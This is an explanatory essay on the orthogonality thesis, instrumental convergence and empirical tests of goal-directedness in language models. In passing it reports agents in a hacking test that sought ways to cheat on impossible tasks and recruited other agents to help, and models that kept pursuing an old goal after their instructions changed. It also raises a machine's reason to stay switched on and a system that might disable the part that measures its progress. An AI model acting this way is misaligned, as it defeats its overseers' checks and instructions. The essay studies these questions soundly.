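# Whether an artificial intelligence would have humanlike goals: the argument that a mind without our evolutionary history could want anything

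## The argument and its terms

Many writers on AI risk argue that intelligence alone would not make a machine care about what people care about, because human wants come from human evolution and a machine has no such past. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the point by comparing a machine with an intelligent alien. The alien evolved, so it would be unsurprising if it cared about food, air, temperature, injury, predators and its young. If its species is social, it may also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of this for its own sake. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and whose motives would be stranger to us than the alien's.

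### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the comparison runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals: predicting, planning and choosing means to ends.
2. That skill can serve almost any goal.
3. Human moral dispositions, such as sympathy and a sense of fairness, come from a particular evolutionary history.
4. An AI does not share that history.
5. So one cannot assume that humanlike morality will appear in an AI just because the AI is intelligent.

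In step 1, Bostrom chooses to define intelligence as skill in planning, because that skill is what matters for predicting what a system would do. He leaves the word "rationality" to philosophers who want it to cover more, such as having sensible desires. A reader who thinks a truly intelligent being must have good values can keep using "intelligent" that way, but will then need another name for the planning skill that a dangerous machine could have without good values.

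Of the remaining premises, step 2 is a matter for philosophy and step 3 for evolutionary theory. No AI has ancestors who hunted or raised children, so step 4 looks like the safest premise. But today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from an enormous amount of text by people who do have such ancestors, and how much of the human past the models pick up from it is an open question.

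The argument concerns what an AI would want, which is separate from what it would know about morality. A moral disposition is a standing tendency to be moved by the interests of others or by norms such as fairness, and having one is different from knowing what morality requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate the difference in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. It could get top marks on a written ethics exam, but its answers would have no influence on what it did next.

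The other distinction is between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a person who learns carpentry because they need a table and a neighbour who learns it for pleasure, though the two look much the same from across the street. Agents with very different final goals can share instrumental ones, a thesis that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Another page of the supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, compares such agents to drivers who are bound for different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. A machine whose goal is to count sand has a reason to stay switched on, because otherwise the counting stops, and an observer might mistake this for a humanlike love of life. When people ask whether an AI would have humanlike goals, they usually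 mean final goals, and behaviour that looks like self-preservation does not settle whether those are humanlike.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who use this argument often move between three claims, and support for one of them can easily pass for support for another.

The possibility claim is that almost any final goal could go together with almost any level of intelligence. Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis, after the right angle between two axes of a graph. Intelligence varies along one axis and final goals along the other, and nearly every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A sound argument that such minds are possible is enough to establish the thesis,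 but it would not show how common they would be. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a weak form of the claim, which is that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips because that goal is tractable. The same reasoning implies that kind agents are possible too.

The dependence claim is that a mind's goals depend on the process that made it. The natural test is to change the process and see whether the goals change too. Under this claim, a machine with no evolutionary past could still have humanlike goals. Bostrom gives an example: if engineers copied a particular person's brain into software in enough detail, the copy might inherit that person's motives, though he warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The copy would never have evolved, so any humanlike goals it had would come from its makers'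 use of a human as the template, as the dependence claim would lead one to expect.

The improbability claim is that the processes that make AI are unlikely to produce humanlike goals unless the makers deliberately and successfully instil them. This claim bears most directly on risk, and it needs evidence about how real systems are made and what goals they turn out to have, which reflection on possible minds cannot replace. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility. He notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of our choosing would be easy in practice, but it also does not imply that doing so would be hard.

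Bostrom also makes an engineering claim that goes beyond the thesis. Just after the sand-counter example, he writes that an AI with a simple goal like that would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. This claim is natural if one pictures a programmer writing the goal into the code, because "count the grains" is short and a full description of human values would be very long. The developers of language models do not set goals that way, so the claim needs a new defence.

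Yudkowsky and Soares say that the orthogonality thesis has no bearing on how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular objective. They argue separately, from the way training works, that the preferences easiest to instil are complex, weird and unintended. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that AI safety advocates are less careful, and that they tend to defend the modest claim that unfriendly AI is possible, then carry on as if they had shown that it is likely. This is a criticism of how they argue, so it can be fair even if the improbability claim is true.

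The wording of step 5 matters for the same reason. "One cannot assume that morality will appear" means only that we lack grounds for expecting it, whereas "morality will not appear" is a prediction. The prediction follows only with the further premise that nothing in the making of an AI could do what evolution did in us. Aeroplanes fly without sharing the history that gave birds flight. Someone who knew only that an aeroplane has no feathered ancestors could not tell whether it would fly without examining its wings.

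Under step 5, anyone who expects good behaviour from a machine must be able to name a cause of it. The same applies to anyone who is certain that machines will turn out hostile. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of a chapter on AI and global risk, describes researchers who combine working algorithms until the result is intelligent, without a deep understanding of how the whole thing works, and still believe it will be friendly. He writes that ignorance of how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, so long as the builders know that they are ignorant. His model of good practice is the civil engineer, who cannot predict whether an arbitrary heap of girders will carry thirty tons but can design a bridge that will.

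### Two kinds of blank slate

People who say an AI "could want anything" often picture the new machine as a blank slate. This could mean that it starts with no knowledge or that it starts with no wants. A newborn baby knows very little but wants milk and warmth from the first hour.

In the best-known early version of the picture, Alan Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He guessed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that a programmer could easily imitate the mechanism. He didn't expect the first child machine to be right, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it correspond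 to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. So even this nearly blank machine would have a history of selection behind it.

Turing's blank sheets are mainly for knowledge, and the builder has to give the machine something like wants before the first lesson. Turing's machine responds to two signals. A punishment signal makes whatever the machine did shortly before less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes it more likely. Turing noted that this presupposes no feelings in the machine. He also saw that reward and punishment could be only part of the teaching, because each signal carries so little information. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The teacher would also need "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders.

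Fifty years later, Yudkowsky (2001) used the words "blank slate" for nearly the reverse case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He asks what would happen if somebody punched a young AI in the nose. A human would feel an urge to hit back. The AI might decide to stand somewhere else next time, or ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. It may well have learned from internet archives that humans retaliate, so it is not blank in knowledge, but it lacks the urge to retaliate. Yudkowsky argues that retaliation in humans depends on complicated evolved machinery, which does not appear in source code by itself. If the AI did hit back, it would do so as an instrumental goal, because it had worked out that hitting back would serve another goal.

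A mind with no goals is also different from a mind with strange ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) observes in *The Universe of Minds* that one could build a system with no final goals, but that it would not be very motivated to accomplish anything. Even a strange goal, such as counting grains of sand, has to come from a source, whether a programmer, a teacher or a training procedure, and the dependence claim is about that source.

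Current language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text. It assigns probabilities to what might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces answers or actions, each receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, much as in Turing's scheme. By the end of pretraining the model has most of its knowledge, but it is much harder to tell what it wants, if it wants anything. Turing foresaw this difficulty when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it.

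### How the idea developed

The idea that intellect is separate from motive goes back at least to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that reason cannot move anyone to act without some passion or desire. Bostrom uses this view to support the orthogonality thesis. If Hume was right, then even if a machine's intelligence led it to true beliefs about right and wrong, those beliefs alone would not give it any motive to act on them. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong.

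In 1984 the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to Yampolskiy, Sloman rejected both a sharp division between things with minds and things without, and a smooth continuum between them. He wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do and then explain the differences by how the systems work. This approach treated the human mind as one of many possible minds, which made it easier to ask what goals other minds might have but did not settle the question.

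Yudkowsky introduced evolution into the argument in 2001, when he saw an AI's lack of evolutionary history largely as a reason for hope. He argued that human goals revolve around an "I" because natural selection acted mainly on individuals, and that a machine's goals would do so only if someone designed them that way. Its designers would not have to suppress selfishness, because selfishness is "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that a superintelligence might want only to serve humanity and feel no wish to free itself. It might equally want only to make paperclips, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. He assumed that the designers would specify its original motives.

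*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2008), the published version of the 2006 draft, shifted the emphasis to the danger of expecting humanlike motives where there are none. Its example is the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and had not asked what a giant bug with a wholly different evolutionary history would find attractive. The chapter also pictures all human minds as a tiny circle on a huge map of possible minds. Whether the size of the map supports any conclusion about likelihood is a separate question. Bostrom's 2012 paper then named the possibility claim the orthogonality thesis and set it beside instrumental convergence.

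Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 and left the possibility claim much as it was, but the technology had changed. Bostrom imagined in 2003 that a designer would specify an AI's motives, whereas developers now train systems whose goals nobody writes down. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore write of "growing" AIs, and in their view any given method of growing makes some preferences easier to instil and others harder.

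Writers disagree about whether the argument corrects anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits without adequate grounds, or is an example of it. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the expectation that an overworked AI would feel vengeful. The engineer Eric Drexler, however, accuses AI safety researchers of assuming that any sufficiently capable system must resemble an animal. People can also make the opposite errors, by expecting an artificial mind to behave like a stereotyped machine (mechanomorphism) or by refusing to recognise humanlike traits in a system that has them (anthropodenial).

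## What it means for a machine to have goals

The claim that an AI could have any goal at all presupposes that an AI can have goals. There are several accounts of what having a goal requires, and the same machine may have goals under one account but not another.

### Prediction, preference and inner causes

Someone playing against a chess computer cannot follow its circuits, but can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when that helps us predict what it will do, so the chess computer has the goal of winning even if nobody has found that goal inside it. A falling stone has no such goal, because physics predicts its path just as well without assuming that it wants to reach the ground.

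Decision theorists start from preferences. Suppose a household robot can fetch tea, coffee or water. Its preferences are complete if, for any two drinks, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it likes one drink at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third. A robot that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and tea to water meets both conditions. A utility function, which gives each option a number, can then represent its preferences, for example with 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water.

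Now suppose that the robot prefers water to tea but is otherwise the same. Its preferences run in a circle, and no numbers fit, because tea's number would have to be both higher and lower than water's. The robot could also lose money for nothing by paying a penny to swap water for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea and a third to swap tea for water, ending up with the drink it started with. Writers on AI call arguments of this sort coherence arguments. With further conditions on how an agent treats gambles, they imply that it acts as if maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study, applied this approach to the choices of language models.

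On a more demanding view, a goal is an inner state that causes behaviour. A person walks to the fridge because they want cheese and believe there is some inside. In a neural network, the equivalent would be a pattern of internal activity that represents an outcome and drives the choice of actions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that researchers who look for goals inside networks rely on this view rather than Dennett's.

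Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse that has learned to search for something yellow. In a maze where only the cheese is yellow, assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly, even though its inner state concerns the colour. An observer could discover the difference by adding a yellow sponge to the maze, but not by watching more runs of the original maze.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

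In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step of coherence arguments, which try to derive goals from intelligence. The reasoning is that a clever system would not throw money away, so it would have a utility function, and so it would pursue whatever that function ranks highest. Shah's objection is that a system can maximise a utility function without trying to achieve anything in the ordinary sense. A robot that does nothing but twitch, for example, maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of twitches and 0 to every other possible history of the world. Even a robot that pays to swap drinks in a circle could have a utility function that favours histories full of such swaps.

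*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply on the forum GreaterWrong, reduces Shah's objection to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The reply accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. As the title indicates, she argues for a pressure towards goals, not that goals must appear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants Shah's logical point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

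A useful account therefore has to limit which utility functions count. It might allow only functions of outcomes, such as who ends up with the cheese, not functions of the system's own movements. It might penalise complicated functions, or require one function to predict what the system would do in many different situations. The twitching robot's function fails the last test because it covers only one history.

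There can be good reasons to expect a system to care about outcomes. For example, if training scored later results, a robot that went round in circles paying pennies would score poorly, so training would tend to remove that behaviour. But this reason depends on how the system is trained and does not follow from the coherence arguments.

### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares how well a candidate goal predicts a system's actions with how well blind guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

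1. Choose the decision to explain, which is the direction the mouse takes, and a candidate goal, which is getting the cheese. Write the goal as a utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This allows for clumsy mice as well as perfect ones, and assumes nothing else about them. In this example, the probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues it. A β of 0 gives a coin flip, and an infinite β gives a mouse that never misses.
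3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. The answer is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which gives a probability of exactly 80%.
4. Score that prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. This is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50.
5. Subtract the score of a coin flip, ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.19.

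A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the cheese's location explains its movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest marking such cases with a minus sign. In small grid-world tests, the score fell towards zero as they mixed more random moves into a good strategy. It also fell when they made the target area larger, because hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to hit it.

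If nobody knows a system's goal, a researcher can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. Shah's objection applies here too, because if the class includes functions of the system's own actions, any system that acts without randomness can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher choose variables other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

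The result therefore depends on the choice of variables, and Rajcic and Søgaard think this means it cannot be objective. The mouse could be said to want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. With two competing mice, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They conclude that such a measure describes only how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

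Their examples show that a single score can't settle what a system wants. But some descriptions are still better than others, because a new experiment, such as the one with the yellow sponge, can rule some out. MacDermott and colleagues already treat the score as evidence relative to the chosen variables, and warn that a low score may only mean that the researcher didn't think of the right ones.

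### Tests on language models

A system may miss a target because it lacks skill or because it does not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose random choices produce towers 15 cm high, a model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. The model scores 2/3 because its towers gain 2 of the 3 cm that its skill would allow over random choices. A less skilled model could still score 1 if its towers were as high as its own skill allowed.

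Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025 on simulated block-stacking. They estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, then gave it a larger task that combined them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait. But the experiment measured effort only towards goals given in the prompt. A model might have stopped early because training had given it a competing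 aim of keeping its answers short.

Behaviour alone also can't rule out that a system has the wrong inner goal and behaves well because doing so is useful to it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both behaviour and internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, find its way through grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

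The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, associations from its training text were competing with the goal it had been given.

Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal near its true position. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the maze had matched the reconstructed map, so many of its errors may come from an inaccurate internal picture of the maze rather than the lack of a goal. However, simple attempts to alter this internal activity did not reliably change the model's moves. The experiment found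 information about the goal inside the model but did not establish that this information causes its behavior, which the inner-cause account requires.

Rajcic and Søgaard had less success with a harder version of the task. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, then used another program to identify from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not store goals in a recognisable form, though sorting points into groups is not much of a goal.

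A goal must also last to guide a long series of actions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, while using messages and news to press them to cut emissions instead. All the newer models they tested held to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted away from it. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and showed them the record of its drift. Many then drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

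In a related test, the researchers rewrote the original instructions partway through a run to make cutting emissions the goal. Two of the models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A model can therefore keep pursuing a goal because of what is in its recent transcript, even when its instructions now set a different one.

### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

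The most familiar picture of a dangerous AI needs more than a strange goal. The AI must also pursue that goal consistently over a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from January of that year, tested whether models tend to fail in a consistent way or an erratic one. They split a model's error into a systematic part, the bias, and a random part, the variance:

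error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. A value of 0 means all the error is systematic, and 1 means it is all random. For example, a researcher could ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times, where the right answer is A, and measure error as the squared distance from a perfect response.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
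|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.0 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| A 70%, and B, C and D 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.8 |

The model in the last row makes half as much error as the one above it and is no more random in absolute terms, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because the ratio measures the share of the error that is random. The study's main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the split, but the researchers found the same general pattern with squared distances.

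The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the question's median had a much more random pattern of errors than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

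Model size had a less uniform effect. The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The larger models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means their grasp of where to go improved faster than their ability to get there reliably.

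Averaging several attempts can reduce the variance in a model's answers. With 320 answers per question from o4-mini, averaging in groups of up to 32 reduced the variance in inverse proportion to group size but did not change the bias. This works for exam questions, but an agent cannot average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results undermine the assumption that intelligent systems automatically behave consistently. They are weaker evidence about goals, because behavior can vary while the goal stays the same. A student who guesses differently each time at a hard physics question may still be determined to pass, and a chess player can try to win every game while varying the opening.

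The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that what training rewarded was close to what the developers intended. They worry that where the two differ, the resulting systematic error would become the main kind of error as models improve. An AI with such an alien goal would pursue it more consistently as it became more capable.

### Whether only living things have goals of their own

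Some writers hold that no present machine can have goals in the sense that matters, even if describing it as having goals predicts its behaviour well. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) bases this view on how living things maintain themselves. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops, so natural selection has given it many internal checks that favour whatever keeps it going. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. According to Heylighen, the distinction between good and bad begins with what helps or threatens the organism's self-maintenance.

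A language model does not produce its own parts and would do nothing to restore its electricity if the supply failed. Heylighen concludes that it has "acquired preferences" from human text and from training, but no inherent values, and that its goals come from its users. He therefore sees no reason to expect it to want to dominate or exterminate anyone. He also argues, from the limits of computation, that instrumental goals would not make up for the missing drive.

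In *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Edge in 2015, the writer S. Abbas Raza similarly argued that only a full Darwinian process, with reproduction, variation and selection, could give a creature purposes independent of its makers. He thought engineers would choose an AI's values whether they programmed it piece by piece or copied the structure of the human brain.

The usual reply is that a system can steer towards an outcome wherever its goal came from and whether or not it feels anything. A heat-seeking missile did not evolve, and it destroys itself on arrival, but it still turns when its target turns. *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* (Cheung, 2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses "want" in this sense, to mean "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", and excludes felt urges from the definition.

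Gowers cites an incident from July 2026 as evidence that AI systems have wants of this kind. As Cheung retells it, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. The test's makers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Although the agents had no bodies to keep alive, those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One of them asked other agents for help, and about 1,200 ended up on the message board that grew out of its request.

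This reply does not refute all of Heylighen's argument. Because a machine lacks a self-maintaining body, there is good reason not to expect hunger, fear or rivalry in it by default, and Yudkowsky said much the same about selfishness in 2001. But that doesn't mean its users or makers control the goals it pursues. Developers who train a system can only reward behaviour and hope that the intended goal results, although Raza assumes that engineers can choose an AI's values.

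The remaining dispute is over how firmly a machine can hold a goal. Heylighen argues that bodily checks give the values of living things a persistence and force that a model's learned preferences lack outside its interactions with users. His critics can answer that preferences learned in training are stored in the model's weights and persist between conversations, and that an agent may do a great deal on its own after a single request. Experiments are needed to find out whether those preferences are ever strong enough to make a model act against its users, because the answer can't be inferred from the fact that a model does not maintain itself.

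## Whether intelligence settles what a mind wants

According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls intelligence and goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so even if a machine can have goals, becoming more intelligent need not push it towards particular ones.

The words "more or less" allow exceptions, such as a system with too little memory for a complicated goal or a mind that wants to be stupid. Bostrom adds that an agent may not count as having a goal unless the goal is built into how it makes decisions, which takes processing power. For example, writing "cure cancer" on a pocket calculator does not give the calculator that goal.

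Intelligence here means skill at planning, so a mind can have odd desires and still be intelligent. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by scheduling his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

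### One planner, two goals

Arbital's version of the main argument for the thesis starts with aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to earn the money. They would need to know how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces a great many. Neither question is about money, so a machine could answer both equally well without being paid, and it could choose its actions based directly on the answers.

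In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument with titanium cubes. They imagine a person who must sell cubes to feed a family. That person would keep selling them even after noticing that cubes are boring, unless something more interesting paid as well. A machine that took whatever action led to the most cubes would keep going too, because boredom would play no part in its choices.

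Suppose a planner runs a workshop with enough power for one day. The planner can make titanium cubes, purify water or do some of each.

| Action | What the planner predicts | Expected cubes | Expected litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the cube press all day | 80% chance of 1,000 cubes, otherwise none | 800 | 0 |
| Run the purifier all day | 90% chance of 500 litres, otherwise none | 0 | 450 |
| Split the day | 400 cubes and 200 litres for certain | 400 | 200 |

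If the planner's utility function counts cubes, the three actions score 800, 0 and 400, and the planner runs the press. If the function counts litres, they score 0, 450 and 200, and the planner runs the purifier. The planner makes the same predictions in both cases. Suppose it learns that cleaning the press beforehand prevents every jam. The expected number of cubes rises to 1,000, which helps a planner that wants cubes but gives it no reason to start making water.

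This planner keeps its goal in a separate part that an engineer could replace. Neural networks and human brains have no obvious part like this, so the example shows less about them.

### Armstrong's three steps

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis without assuming a replaceable utility function. He concedes that it is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Others are too unwieldy, because no agent could function if it needed twenty years each time it checked its goal. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He argues for it in three steps, each closer than the last to machines that people might build.

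Armstrong starts with idealised agents. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives, about as well as any agent could. Any measurable goal can supply the reward signal, so there is a version of AIXI for each one. However, no computer could run AIXI, and the versions that a computer could run in principle would need enormous computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines an AIXI-like being that wants some goal and uses its vast intelligence to design the best agent for that goal that could exist in our world.

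This is an illustration more than a proof, because if no intelligent agent with that goal could exist in our world, the designer would fail. But it leads to three claims that anyone who rejects the thesis must accept about some goal: a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive could not build an efficient agent that pursued it, no course of training or evolution could produce such an agent, and even a well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve the goal could not do so. Armstrong finds the last claim contrary to everything we know about human nature.

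Armstrong next considers AIs of roughly human ability. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of a person would have that person's goals. To extend the range beyond human goals, he turns instrumental goals into final ones. People threatened with a gun will do almost anything, including things that nobody wants for their own sake, without becoming less intelligent. He proposes combining the one making the threat and the one threatened in a single system. A simple part would measure progress towards the chosen goal and punish failure, and a human-level part would do the work to avoid punishment.

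It is doubtful whether such a system would really have the chosen goal. The only goal of its intelligent part is to avoid punishment, which it might do better by disabling the part that measures progress. Armstrong answers that a humanlike worker would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. He also describes other methods, such as randomly changing an AI and then restoring the ability it lost, or building an agent whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans.

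Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable at the last step, superintelligence, because any process that raised a machine far above human ability might produce only machines with certain goals. He distinguishes incompleteness, where no superintelligence we built could have certain large categories of goals, from convergence, where every superintelligence would end up with one of a few goals. Convergence would have to happen even if the makers knew about it and tried to prevent it. Makers with immoral aims, for example, would use every trick they knew to stop their AI from coming to care about morality. He admits that incompleteness is harder to rule out.

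He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make cubes. The AI would ask the Oracle what each plan would lead to and choose the one that produced the most cubes, so together they would act as a superintelligent cube-maker. The AI could compare only the plans it thought to ask about, unless the Oracle also suggested plans. But any superintelligence must be able to devise plans and predict their results, and it would be strange if this general skill worked only for a few special goals.

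Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for AIs that people could build, but do not prove it. In practice, a particular team will build an AI by particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to such a team that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

### Possible, no harder, equally likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that minds with strange goals are possible. A stronger one, which Arbital calls the strong form, is that wanting a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to reach it. Impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, are not counterexamples, because an agent offered a fortune to achieve them would fail too. But the strong form would be false if a machine that wanted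 to make cubes needed a blind spot to stop it noticing that cubes are pointless, and planned less well as a result. The strongest claim is that intelligent machines are as likely to have one goal as any other.

People can have almost any combination of shoe size and vocabulary, yet the two are correlated across the whole population because small children have small feet and know few words. Similarly, every combination of intelligence and goal might be possible, and most highly intelligent machines might still share a few goals.

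The argument goes wrong when someone concludes that an AI will almost certainly have a bad goal because it could have any goal and few possible goals are good for people. This treats the goals of real machines as something like a random draw from all possible goals, which neither the workshop example nor Armstrong's steps support. The critic who counted two and a half orthogonality theses partly blames the name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In the critic's small online poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers that were only about what is possible.

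Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals invites the same confusion, because it could mean either that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that all are about equally common. His arguments support only the first reading. Geraschenko (2016) complained that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they try to draw conclusions from it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, rejects what he calls its practical version because he thinks education and knowledge can make people morally better.

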